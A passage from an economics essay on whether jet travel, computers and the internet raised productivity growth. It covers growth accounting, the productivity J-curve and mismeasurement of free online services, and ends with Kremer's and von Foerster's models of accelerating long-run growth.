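They then estimated how much this helped firms invent. Each location's access to knowledge is a sum over all the other locations:

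knowledge access = sum of (patents held in each other place × travel time to it^β)

The exponent β is negative, so distant patents count for less. Faster flights make them count for more, and the number of new patents rises with access. By this estimate, shorter travel times increased patenting by 3.5 percent a year, or 79.5 percent of the actual growth.

That share seems too large to take at face value. Pauly and Stipanicic estimated it by comparing establishments in the same city whose access to knowledge improved by different amounts, after removing the national trend in each technology. This is a sensible way to find out whether better access helps one laboratory more than another, but it is less informative about the national total, because a laboratory with better access may patent an invention that a competitor would otherwise have patented a year later.

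The regional results are easier to believe. In 1950 the South and West produced less than half as many patents per person as the Northeast and Midwest, and by 2010 the gap had closed. During the period studied, patenting grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster in the South and West, and shorter travel times account for 35 percent of that difference.

### Local gains and national gains

In *Long-Range Growth*, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2018) examined how long-distance flights affect cities around the world. Cities with more flights are usually richer, but airlines also add flights to places that are already growing. To separate cause from effect, they used rules that require extra crew on flights of more than 12 hours. An airliner covers about 6,000 miles in that time, so direct flights become much less common beyond that distance.

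Two cities 5,900 miles apart are therefore much more likely to have a direct flight than two cities 6,100 miles apart, although the extra 200 miles should make little other difference to business between them. A city is lucky if many large cities are just inside the limit rather than just outside it. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the study covers 819 cities with major airports. It measures their economic activity using satellite images of lights at night, which are available for all of them.

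Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott found that places around airports with better connections became brighter at night. Links between businesses also increased, and the new investment went mostly from rich countries to middle-income ones, with little reaching the poorest. They also found that one air connection tends to lead to others, and that air links increase inequality between places.

A result of this kind can be correct even if world output did not increase. Suppose a company is going to build one factory and chooses a city with a direct flight over a similar city without one. Comparing the two cities shows a difference of one factory, but the flight only changed where the factory was built. Some of the investment was probably new, since managers may not put money into a place they cannot easily visit, but comparing cities does not show how much was new and how much would otherwise have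 gone elsewhere.

The effect on ideas could be larger than any of this, because an idea can be used in a second place without becoming less useful in the first. If jets raised patenting by 3.5 percent a year, American firms were filing about two-thirds more patents after 15 years than they would have otherwise. This should eventually have raised productivity, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Bakker and colleagues' estimates show TFP growth rising slightly in the 1960s, while Gordon's older series shows a decline after 1964. A growth effect would require a lasting acceleration, but Gordon's series also shows slow growth after the early 1970s, when jets already carried nearly all air passengers.

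## Computers

American productivity growth halved after 1973, just as computing power began to grow rapidly. Intel released its first microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip, in 1971. Between 1974 and 1988 the leading chipmakers cut the width of the smallest component from 5,000 nanometres to 1,000, so about 25 times as many fitted into the same area. Yet Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) report in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* that output per hour outside farming grew by only 1.56 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. The average since 1889 was about 2.25 percent.

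In 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who pioneered growth accounting, remarked that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this the Solow paradox. It raises the questions of why computers added so little to growth and why growth had slowed.

### Fast growth with a small income share

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then both at the Federal Reserve, concluded that people had simply expected too much of computers. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, found that the stock of computer hardware, adjusted for quality, grew by 17.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1995. Hardware earned 1.4 percent of business income in those years, so its contribution (income share times growth rate) was:

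0.014 × 17.5 percent ≈ 0.24 percentage points a year

If hours worked had grown as fast, they would have added more than 12 points, because labour's share is about 0.7. The table gives figures for three periods. Its contributions differ slightly from the products of the averages because Oliner and Sichel multiplied year by year.

| Period | Growth of hardware per year | Hardware's income share | Hardware's contribution to output growth | Contribution of hardware, software and communication equipment |
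|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 31.4% | 1.0% | 0.28 points | 0.51 points |
| 1991–1995 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 0.24 points | 0.54 points |
| 1996–1999 | 36.0% | 1.8% | 0.62 points | 1.08 points |

At these rates the stock of hardware grew several hundredfold between 1974 and 1995, but its income share hardly rose, because computers became cheaper almost as fast as firms bought more computing power. Computers also lose value quickly, so they must earn a lot each year, which makes their income share larger than it would otherwise be. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30 percent of its value a year to depreciation and another 34 percent to falling prices. To leave the normal net return of 4 percent, it had to earn 68 cents a year for every dollar it was worth. If all hardware earned that much, an income share of 1.8 percent implies a stock worth only about 2.6 percent of a year's output.

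Information technology has remained a small share of the economy. Jones puts it at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of value added since 1985, although people now carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. He calculates that even an infinite amount of software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP and other tasks would still take as long. The result assumes that extra software is a poor substitute for those tasks.

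Computers earned too small a share of income to lift productivity growth in the 1980s, but this does not explain why productivity growth fell. Oliner and Sichel acknowledge that growth accounting attributes most of the fall to an unexplained drop in TFP growth. Some economists have blamed computers themselves, arguing that firms took a long time to learn how to use them. The slowdown was probably too large for this to be the full explanation. If output per hour had kept growing by 3.3 percent a year after 1973, instead of 1.6 percent, it would have been about 45 percent higher by 1995. All information technology earned about 5 percent of business income in the early 1990s, so to explain the whole gap, learning to use it would have had to cost many times what it earned.

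### Making computers and using them

Output per hour grew by 1.61 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.66 percent from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel divided the increase among its sources.

| Source | Contribution to the increase |
|---|---|
| Using more information technology per hour worked | 0.46 points |
| More efficient production of computers and the chips in them | 0.26 points |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 points |
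| TFP growth in all other industries | 0.32 points |
| Other capital per hour worked | 0.04 points |
| Slower improvement in workers' skills | −0.13 points |
| Total | 1.05 points |

Using information technology and making computers thus account for about two-thirds of the acceleration. Using the technology adds capital, as when a bank buys faster computers, while making computers raises TFP, as when a chipmaker gets twice as many chips from the same workers and equipment.

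Oliner and Sichel estimated chipmakers' productivity gains from prices. If chip prices collapse while labour and equipment costs stay steady, manufacturers must be getting more from the same inputs, or they would go out of business. On this reasoning, TFP in chipmaking grew by 45 percent a year in the late 1990s. Chips were only 0.9 percent of business output, but such fast growth still added 0.41 points a year. Weak demand could also have pushed prices down, since Asia and Latin America were in crisis in 1997 and 1998. But Intel's profit margin rose from 20 percent of sales in the early 1990s to 25 percent in the late 1990s, which is evidence against that explanation.

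Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found a smaller gain from using computers than Oliner and Sichel did. They estimated that hardware added 0.17 points a year to output growth from 1974 to 1995 and 0.36 points from 1996 to 1998, according to Oliner and Sichel, whose own estimates were 0.27 and 0.58. Jorgenson and Stiroh included the services of owner-occupied houses and household durables in output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total. They also assumed that equipment becomes productive only a year after purchase, which lowers the estimate when purchases are growing fast. The size of the contribution is uncertain, but it roughly doubled in both sets of estimates. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an emerging consensus that making and using the new equipment had both contributed substantially.

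Robert Gordon disagreed at first. In 1999 he argued that more efficient production of computers explained the entire improvement in the productivity trend, about 0.3 points, and that the rest of the rise was a temporary lift from a strong economy. Revised national accounts later that year led him to raise his estimate of the trend improvement to about 0.5 points, which left some room for the benefits of using computers. The explanation of a purely temporary lift also became less plausible when fast growth continued after the 2001 recession.

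### The end of the boom

The boom lasted about nine years. Byrne and colleagues divide annual growth in output per hour in the same way for the years before, during and after the boom. The table gives the figures in percentage points.

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
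| TFP growth in all other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Making and using information technology account for about half of the acceleration over the whole boom. The other half came from TFP growth in the rest of the economy, which rose from almost nothing to 0.90 percentage points and then fell back. If computers helped retailers, banks and wholesalers reorganise their work, they also caused much of this second half. Growth accounting cannot show whether they did, because it treats TFP as a residual. Both halves disappeared after 2004, so this uncertainty affects only how much of the boom to credit to computers.

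The contribution from making equipment fell partly because computer, chip and communication-equipment makers moved much of their production abroad. Their share of American business output fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. The contribution from using the equipment also halved, but the move abroad cannot explain that, since American firms could still buy what foreign factories made.

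The productivity slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, as Byrne and colleagues note, so the crisis is not a good explanation either. Slow recovery may have prolonged the slowdown. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) examined 32 OECD countries and found that productivity growth fell after 2004 in 27 of them, which suggests that the cause was not specific to American firms.

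Byrne and colleagues nevertheless answered no to the question in their title. The official price index for microprocessors barely fell in 2012, after falling about 50 percent a year up to 2007, which suggested that progress had almost stopped. They suspected that the index relied on list prices that Intel had stopped cutting on older chips. Their own index, which used only each chip's launch price, fell 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. They projected that output per hour would grow 1.8 percent a year, or about 2.5 percent if faster progress in information technology spread to other industries. Fernald projected 1.9 percent. Chad Syverson pointed out in *Will history repeat itself?* that electrification had also slowed before accelerating a second time.

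The second acceleration did not come in the following years. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson puts productivity growth throughout the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year. Chips did improve, as Byrne and colleagues documented, but not enough to raise national productivity growth, which picked up again only from mid-2022.

In the published figures, the computer boom raised the level of output per hour but not its long-run growth rate. Output per hour grew 3.06 percent a year for nine years instead of 1.56 percent, which left it about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to exactly its earlier rate. Even with the boom included, growth from 1974 to 2012 averaged only about 1.9 percent a year, below the long-run average. Anyone who thinks computers permanently raised the growth rate therefore has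 to argue that the published figures are wrong.

### The productivity J-curve

The best-developed argument of this kind concerns investment that statisticians do not count. A firm that buys computers also has to train its staff, change its procedures and often design new products. Like building a factory, this work costs money now and pays off for years. But if a firm pays employees to redesign the organisation, national accounts usually record their wages as a cost and do not count the result as output.

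Suppose a retailer has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. In the first year it assigns ten of them to set up an online shop and train the others. Recorded output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the ten workers have produced an asset. If it is worth 10 units, total output is still 100 and productivity has not changed.

In the second year the ten return to their old jobs and the online shop adds 3 units of sales, so recorded output rises to 103 with the same number of workers. Measured productivity jumps by 14 percent and ends 3 percent above where it started, although the firm is not getting more from its inputs. The 3 extra units are the return on an asset that the statistics leave out, just as a new machine would raise output without raising TFP. A graph of the error in measured productivity dips and then rises above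 zero, like a slanted J.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, derive the error for a whole economy. For each type of equipment it is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (q − 1) × (I / Y) × (g_I − g_K)

I / Y is measured investment in that equipment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. The ratio q is the total value a firm creates for each dollar of measured investment. If a dollar spent on software goes with two dollars of training and reorganisation, q is 3. If software investment is 2 percent of output and grows 10 percentage points faster than the capital stock, measured TFP growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 10, or 0.4 percentage points a year. When investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, measured TFP growth is too high. When the two grow at the same rate, the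 error is zero, even if firms still invest heavily in training and reorganisation.

The three economists estimated q from companies' stock market values. Investors value everything that will earn a firm money, whether or not it is on the balance sheet. If firms with an extra $1 of computers are worth $3 more, the other $2 should be the value of assets that accountants missed. Among the American companies they compared, an extra $1 of accumulated research and development was associated with about $1.90 to $3.00 of market value. An earlier study by Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues found as much as $11.80 of market value for each $1 of computers, with a standard error of about $4.

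The method works only if share prices are right on average and the extra value comes from past spending. A firm with a near-monopoly may be worth far more than its assets, and if such firms also own a lot of computers, the method would count their monopoly profits as hidden capital. Investors can also be too optimistic about technology companies, as they were in the late 1990s.

Michael Kiley had reached a more extreme result in 1999. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and he estimated that from 1985 to 1998 the disruption outweighed the benefits and computers lowered output growth by 0.27 percentage points a year. Oliner and Sichel thought he exaggerated. His model implies that the costs of disruption drop sharply once the wave of investment ends, whereas firms keep paying for support and training even with mature systems.

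### Could hidden investment make the boom permanent?

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures when hidden investment related to hardware and software is counted. In their 2018 draft, they found a larger effect for software than for hardware.

A correction of 15.9 percent is slightly larger than the whole gain in output per hour from the boom. Its effect on growth rates depends on when it built up. The table roughly estimates this effect under three assumptions about timing, by adding the correction to the TFP growth that Byrne and colleagues measured. It uses their 2004–2012 rate to approximate growth in the years up to 2017.

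| TFP growth per year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Correction spread evenly from 1974 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Correction spread evenly from 1995 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Whole correction after 2004 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Part of the correction for uncounted investment must belong to the boom itself or to earlier decades, because business investment in computers more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1999, and the formula implies the largest errors when investment grows fastest. That part raises growth in those years too. Assigning the whole correction to the years after 2004 would make the slowdown vanish, but that timing is not believable. Spreading it evenly from 1995 is more reasonable, given the larger role of software. Growth after 2004 would then have been substantially faster than before 1995, by about 0.6 points, but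 only half as fast as during the boom.

In a more recent study, *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020. In the United States, hidden investment related to software lowered measured TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, or up to 1.6 points when research and organisational capital are included. These are maximum effects, so they cannot be added to every year's growth. The measurement errors were much smaller in Europe and Japan.

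The data are limited. Companies do not report their software separately, so Bounfour and colleagues assigned each firm its industry's average ratio of software to total assets. When the stock market in one country seemed to value an asset at less than its cost, they treated the result as an anomaly and used the estimate for all five countries instead. This choice tends to enlarge the corrections for Europe and Japan, so it is more striking that they were still small.

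Growth also slowed in Europe and Japan, where uncounted investment explains little of the slowdown. Uncounted investment could still be the main cause in the United States, where firms spent more on software and reorganisation, but then growth would have had to slow in different places for different reasons at about the same time. It would be less of a coincidence if a common cause slowed growth in all the rich countries and uncounted investment made the American slowdown look somewhat worse than it was.

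The formula also limits how long a correction can keep raising the growth rate. Measured growth stays too low only while hidden investment grows faster than the hidden capital stock. For the error to last indefinitely, firms would have to devote an ever larger share of output to software, training and reorganisation, which no economy can do. Counting hidden investment can therefore shift measured growth from one decade to another and make the computer era look less disappointing, but by itself it cannot turn a rise in the level of output into a permanent rise in the growth rate. That would require the new capital to sustain faster technical progress after investment had settled down. Syverson, who helped to develop the J-curve, does not expect such a lasting effect, based on the historical pattern. In his 2026 essay he writes that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage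 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two.

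## The internet

When the American productivity boom ended in 2004, the country had about 12 broadband connections per 100 people, enough for roughly three in ten households. By 2015, 80 percent of households had broadband, and smartphones and social networks had become part of daily life. Yet growth in output per hour fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent a year in 2005–2015, according to *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016).

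Internet access may have raised output too little to offset whatever else was slowing growth. Output statistics may also leave out much of what the internet provides.

### Broadband and measured output

Countries buy more broadband as they get richer, so simply comparing broadband use with growth would overstate broadband's effect. *Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (Czernich et al., 2009) therefore looked for differences in broadband use that did not come from recent growth. Early broadband mostly ran over existing telephone and television cables, so countries that already had dense networks could connect more people. The paper used these older networks to predict broadband use in 25 OECD countries from 1996 to 2007, and tested whether countries with higher predicted use grew faster. The networks did not predict the spread of mobile phones or computers, which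 makes it less likely that dense networks were just a sign of countries that adopt every new technology early.

Czernich and co-authors estimated that income per person was 2.7 to 3.9 percent higher after a country introduced broadband. They also estimated that 10 more broadband users per 100 people raised growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

The gain of 2.7 to 3.9 percent is a plausible level effect, but the estimate for annual growth is far too large to describe a permanent change. By 2015 the United States had about 31 home broadband connections per 100 people (80 percent of 123 million households, in a population of 321 million), up from about 12 in 2004. According to the estimate, that increase of 19 would have added 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points to annual growth. Output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year, which would mean it would have shrunk without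 broadband. The data for the 25 countries end in 2007, when all of them were still rolling out broadband, and during a roll-out a level effect looks the same as a permanent increase in growth.

Submarine cables gradually brought fast internet to Africa's coast. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) used the timing of the cables' arrival and maps of the cable network on land to work out where and when fast internet became available. They then compared the change in employment in connected places with the change over the same period in unconnected ones, which removes the effect of any boom that helped both.

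Three datasets covering 12 countries show large increases in employment. Less educated workers gained too, although most of the increase was in higher-skill occupations. In the countries with data on firms, new firms entered, and productivity and exports rose. Average incomes also rose.

### Why national growth could still slow

A gain of 2.7 to 3.9 percent spread over ten years adds about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. American productivity growth fell by 1.5 points. Broadband could therefore have raised growth by as much as the more modest estimate implies without preventing a slowdown or making it much milder.

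The boost to growth also ends when the roll-out does. Cai and Wu's 2026 study of Chinese cities from 2005 to 2019 related growth in income per person to growth in broadband use, rather than to the number of users. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in broadband use went with an extra 0.4 points of income growth. On this estimate, a city where everyone is already connected gets no further boost. Broadband was still a good investment, with an estimated return of 21 percent a year.

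A comparison of cities also counts as growth any business that better connected cities took from others, just as a study of airports counts a factory that would otherwise have been built elsewhere. Hjort and Poulsen checked for this and found little or no displacement of jobs, so the African countries as a whole probably gained. But some of that gain was probably catch-up growth, which is poor evidence about growth at the frontier.

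The slowdown after 2004 affected nearly all rich countries, and Syverson found that countries where more households had broadband in 2007 slowed about as much as the others. A difference of 10 percentage points in access was associated with a difference of only 0.01 points in the slowdown (standard error 0.08). If broadband had permanently raised growth by close to 1 point a year, the best-connected countries should have slowed noticeably less.

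### Why a free service adds little to GDP

GDP values goods and services at the prices people pay for them, so a free web search adds nothing directly. Advertisers pay the search company, but statisticians subtract that spending as a business cost, just as they subtract a baker's spending on flour. Households' spending on phones and internet connections does count, though it may be tiny for the number of hours people spend online.

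Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, argue that it is mostly right for GDP to exclude free online services. Using them mainly takes the user's own time. Someone who spends an evening on social media combines things she has bought, such as a phone and a connection, with her own time to produce something she enjoys. Economists call this nonmarket production. Watching television and playing football with one's children are also nonmarket production, and GDP has never included the enjoyment people get from them. One could treat online advertising as a household payment for the services it finances, but the sums are too small to affect growth much.

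This is a good defence of GDP as a measure of market output. It also means that GDP can become a worse guide to how well people live if technology improves their leisure faster than their work.

### Paying people to give up online services

Economists measure the benefit that GDP leaves out as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. When a service is free, the surplus is its whole value to the user. Researchers estimated the surplus from online shopping before they studied social media. *How much is social media worth?* cites a finding that eBay's buyers gained a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, and $7 billion in total.

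Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers had no price to observe, so in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* they asked people to choose between keeping a service and being paid to go without it. If half of the participants turn down 20 dollars a month, the median value is about 20 dollars. Hypothetical answers are not very reliable, so they also ran versions in which participants gave up Facebook for a time in exchange for payment. They concluded that digital goods had produced large gains in well-being that GDP and productivity figures do not measure. They suggest supplementing the national accounts by regularly repeating the experiments, which are cheap, for a large sample of goods.

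The answers are hard to add up. A person who gives up Facebook alone loses touch with friends who are still there, so she may ask for more than Facebook is worth to the group. But she can also switch to a rival service, so her answer may understate the value of social media in general. The experiments also measure the total value of a service, whereas the productivity slowdown concerns how much faster or slower that value grew than before.

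### Comparing the uncounted benefits with the missing output

Syverson turned the slowdown into a sum of money that the uncounted benefits would have to match. On a measure that covers the whole economy, growth in output per hour fell by 0.324 percentage points per quarter after 2004. Over the 43 quarters to late 2015 this compounds to 15 percent:

1.00324^43 ≈ 1.15

Without the slowdown, American GDP would have been about 2.7 trillion dollars higher than its actual level of about 18 trillion, or 8,400 dollars more per person. Uncounted benefits would have had to grow by that amount since 2004 to explain the whole slowdown. That is 23 dollars a day per person, slightly more than the average American earned in an hour after tax.

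He then updated existing estimates of what the internet is worth to consumers. The four estimates based on demand for broadband ranged from 17 to 132 billion dollars a year, less than 5 percent of the missing output. They cover free services indirectly, because people pay for a connection to use those services.

The largest estimate used a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, who valued the internet by the time people spend on it. They found it was worth at most 3 percent of "full income", which is ordinary income plus the value of leisure. Syverson valued all 10.8 hours of the average person's daily free time at the after-tax wage of 21.90 dollars an hour, or about 86,300 dollars a year. Adding disposable income of 42,100 dollars gives a full income of 128,400 dollars, and 3 percent of that is about 3,850 dollars. After subtracting the benefit to people who already had broadband in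 2004, he arrived at 842 billion dollars a year, less than a third of the missing output.

He called these assumptions generous, and the value he placed on leisure certainly is. But the 3 percent comes from 2005 data, before smartphones, and he applied it to both years. His calculation therefore includes the spread of broadband to more people but not any increase in its value to each user. To fill the whole gap, the internet's value to the average user would have had to rise from 3 to about 8.6 percent of full income. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

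Other figures make this explanation less likely. Syverson added up the output of the industries that make computers and electronics, provide computer services, or supply information, including telephone and internet companies. Their real output grew by 64 percent between 2004 and 2015. If all the missing output had come from these industries, their real output would have grown almost fivefold.

He also examined national income, which should equal GDP but is calculated from different sources. If firms were paying workers to make products that the firms then gave away, income would exceed measured output. Income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and came from high profits rather than high wages.

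The gap between missing output and uncounted benefits later widened. Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018) quotes Syverson, who puts the missing output at $4 trillion and the largest estimate of those benefits at about $900 billion.

### Measurement errors before and after 2004

Output statistics also missed much of the benefit of older inventions. Byrne and colleagues note that video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by around 80 percent. The index missed that fall and so overstated inflation, which made measured growth too low. In the 1990s a government commission led by Michael Boskin estimated that overlooked new goods and quality improvements were worth at least 0.5 percent a year.

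The official record understates the gains from electric light, as it does the gains from web search. In a history of lighting published in the 1990s, William Nordhaus calculated the price of light, meaning the cost of a given amount of brightness for a given time. An ordinary price index follows the prices of candles, lamps and fuel, so it can miss most of the saving when a household replaces candles with an electric bulb that gives far more light for the same money. Nordhaus found that the price of light had fallen much further since 1800 than such an index would show.

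A constant measurement error cannot explain a slowdown. If statisticians had missed 0.5 percentage points of growth every year, true growth in output per hour would have fallen from 3.3 percent to 1.8 percent instead of from the measured 2.8 percent to 1.3 percent, and the drop would still be 1.5 points. The error would have had to grow from 0.5 to 2 points to account for the whole slowdown.

Byrne and colleagues found no evidence that measurement error increased after 2004. They corrected the official figures for the falling price of computers and communication equipment, for software and for other investment that the accounts leave out. These corrections raised estimated growth after 2004, but they raised it more between 1995 and 2004, because the United States made much more of its own computer equipment then. Corrections for better internet access and online shopping, however, added about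 0.05 percentage points more per year after 2004 than before. With all the corrections included, the slowdown in output per hour was slightly larger than in the official figures.

The slowdown was also particularly clear in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retailing and manufacturing. If free digital services were hiding the growth, most of the decline should have been in industries whose output is hard to measure.

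Official figures put productivity growth at 2.0 percent a year over the 60 years to 2017. The Harvard economist Feldstein argued that this was too low, perhaps much too low, and that the recent decline needed reconsidering. He may well be right about the long-run average, and the history of lighting supports him. But if the true rate was higher throughout the period, the internet years do not stand out from the decades before them.

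On Syverson's most generous estimate, the uncounted benefits of broadband grew by about 2,600 dollars per person between 2004 and 2015. This is 6 percent of disposable income, or a little over half a percentage point a year. Americans were meaningfully better off than GDP showed. But the Boskin commission thought the statistics were missing roughly half a point a year before broadband, so even this estimate does not imply that welfare growth sped up. The whole gain in Syverson's calculation also comes from new people getting broadband, and four-fifths of households already had it by 2015. For the internet to have raised the long-run growth of welfare, free online services would have to keep becoming more valuable to their existing users, and at a faster rate than older inventions did.

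## Which curve fits the past 100,000 years

No technology since 1870 has clearly raised the growth rate for good, but the world economy now grows thousands of times faster than it did in the Stone Age. Researchers disagree about whether growth sped up smoothly as the economy became larger, or jumped a few times and stayed roughly constant in between.

### Growth rates since the Stone Age

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) compiles estimates of world population going back a million years. The table uses these estimates up to 1500. GWP for the same years is population multiplied by Roodman's figures for income per person, which are 400 dollars in 10,000 BC and earlier, 467 in AD 1, 453 in 1000 and 566 in 1500. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, the table uses Roodman's assumption that income per person rose in step with population. The growth rates after 1500 are Maddison's,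 extended to 2019 with Roodman's total for that year.

| Period | Population growth per year | GWP growth per year | Years for GWP to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–25,000 BC | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | 160,000 |
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 0.003% | 0.003% | 22,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.0045% | 0.0046% | 15,000 |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 0.13% | 540 |
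| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1,700 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.14% | 500 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.32% | 220 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40% | 0.93% | 75 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80% | 2.1% | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 1.8% | 38 |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 14 |
| 1973–2000 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 23 |
| 2000–2019 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 19 |

Kremer's series has no estimate for 100,000 BC. If the population grew steadily over the period covered by the first row, it would have been about 2.4 million that year. The first three rows are little better than guesses, and they conflict with radiocarbon evidence that some forager populations grew by 0.04 percent a year.

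Even so, the table is good enough to rule out the two simplest curves. World output rose from about 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BC to 73.6 trillion in 2019. If it had risen along a straight line, it would have reached 61 trillion dollars by AD 1, nearly 800 times the estimate of 79 billion. If it had grown at a constant percentage rate, that rate would have been 0.09 percent a year, and output in AD 1 would have been about 12 trillion dollars, still 150 times the estimate. No plausible error in the ancient figures could explain either difference. At 0.09 percent a year, the world economy would also have grown by less than 2 percent in total between 2000 and 2019, but it actually doubled.

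### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

The simplest way to describe smooth acceleration is to assume that each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by the same factor. Call that factor 2^B. Two doublings multiply the growth rate by 4^B, three by 8^B, and in general the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, as in the equation given earlier for the three shapes of growth:

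growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is again output and s is a constant. If B is 0.5, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so the next doubling takes 71 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 71, 50, 35 and 25 years, and so on. Together, the endless series of doublings takes 341 years, so output becomes infinite by then.

The same thing happens for any B above zero, however small. With B at 0.01, each doubling takes 99.3 percent as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 14,500 years. Every doubling takes the full 100 years only when B is zero, and output then stays finite forever.

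Calculus gives the date directly. The equation says that output rises by s × y^(1+B) per unit of time, and its solution is:

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

Here y₀ is output at the start. The expression in brackets shrinks steadily, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero, which happens at:

t = 1 / (B × initial growth rate)

An economy that grows by 2 percent a year with B at 0.5 therefore has 100 years left.

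### More people, more ideas

An equation that fits the past is more convincing if there is a reason why a larger economy should grow faster. Kremer's explanation starts from the fact that discovering an idea takes the same effort no matter how many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

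He combines this with the Malthusian mechanism in three equations. In the notation used earlier for England, output depends on technology A, the number of people L and a fixed amount of land Z:

Y = A × L^(1−α) × Z^α

Because population growth brings income per person back to its old level, population grows at the growth rate of A divided by α. With α at one third, technology that is 1 percent better eventually supports about 3 percent more people. Finally, technology improves in proportion to the number of potential inventors, at a rate of g × L, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting these together gives:

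population growth rate = (g / α) × L

More people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. Income per person stays the same, so total output is proportional to population and follows the accelerating equation with B equal to 1.

Kremer also considered a less favourable case, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. The same number of inventors then produces slower and slower percentage growth. Population growth still rises with population, but only in proportion to L^(1−α), so B falls to about two thirds. Growth can therefore accelerate even if ideas become harder to find.

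In the model, growth depends on the number of people whose ideas can reach a place, so populous countries need not grow faster than small ones. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use technology invented by at least as many people. Kremer therefore also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change.

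His main test related the growth rate of world population to its size. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year (standard error 0.03), and growth was near zero when population was near zero, as the model predicts. The slope is less certain than the standard error suggests, because it doubled to 1.1 when he used only 11 evenly spaced dates.

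A correlation like this could also arise if existing technology sped up the development of new technology, regardless of population size. Kremer calculated that this explanation would require the growth rate of technology to rise eightfold whenever the level of technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

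Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted such a curve before Kremer, in a 1960 paper in *Science*. They used 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years. When they extended the curve forward, it reached an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster and his colleagues based the shape of their curve on how people interact. If two separate populations each grow by 1 percent a year, so does their total, which means exponential growth needs no interaction between people. But people compete for food, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. Von Foerster's group thought that in humans cooperation had outweighed competition.

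Kremer thought they had offered the date as a joke. Demographers nevertheless attacked the article as "ridiculous", and the three defended their mathematics, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The economist Javier Birchenall, whose assessment is reported in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), points out that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the doomsday equation came closer.

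World population did not fall below the curve until around 1993. For 2020, the curve gives a population of more than 25 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026). The actual population was about 8.3 billion in late 2026.

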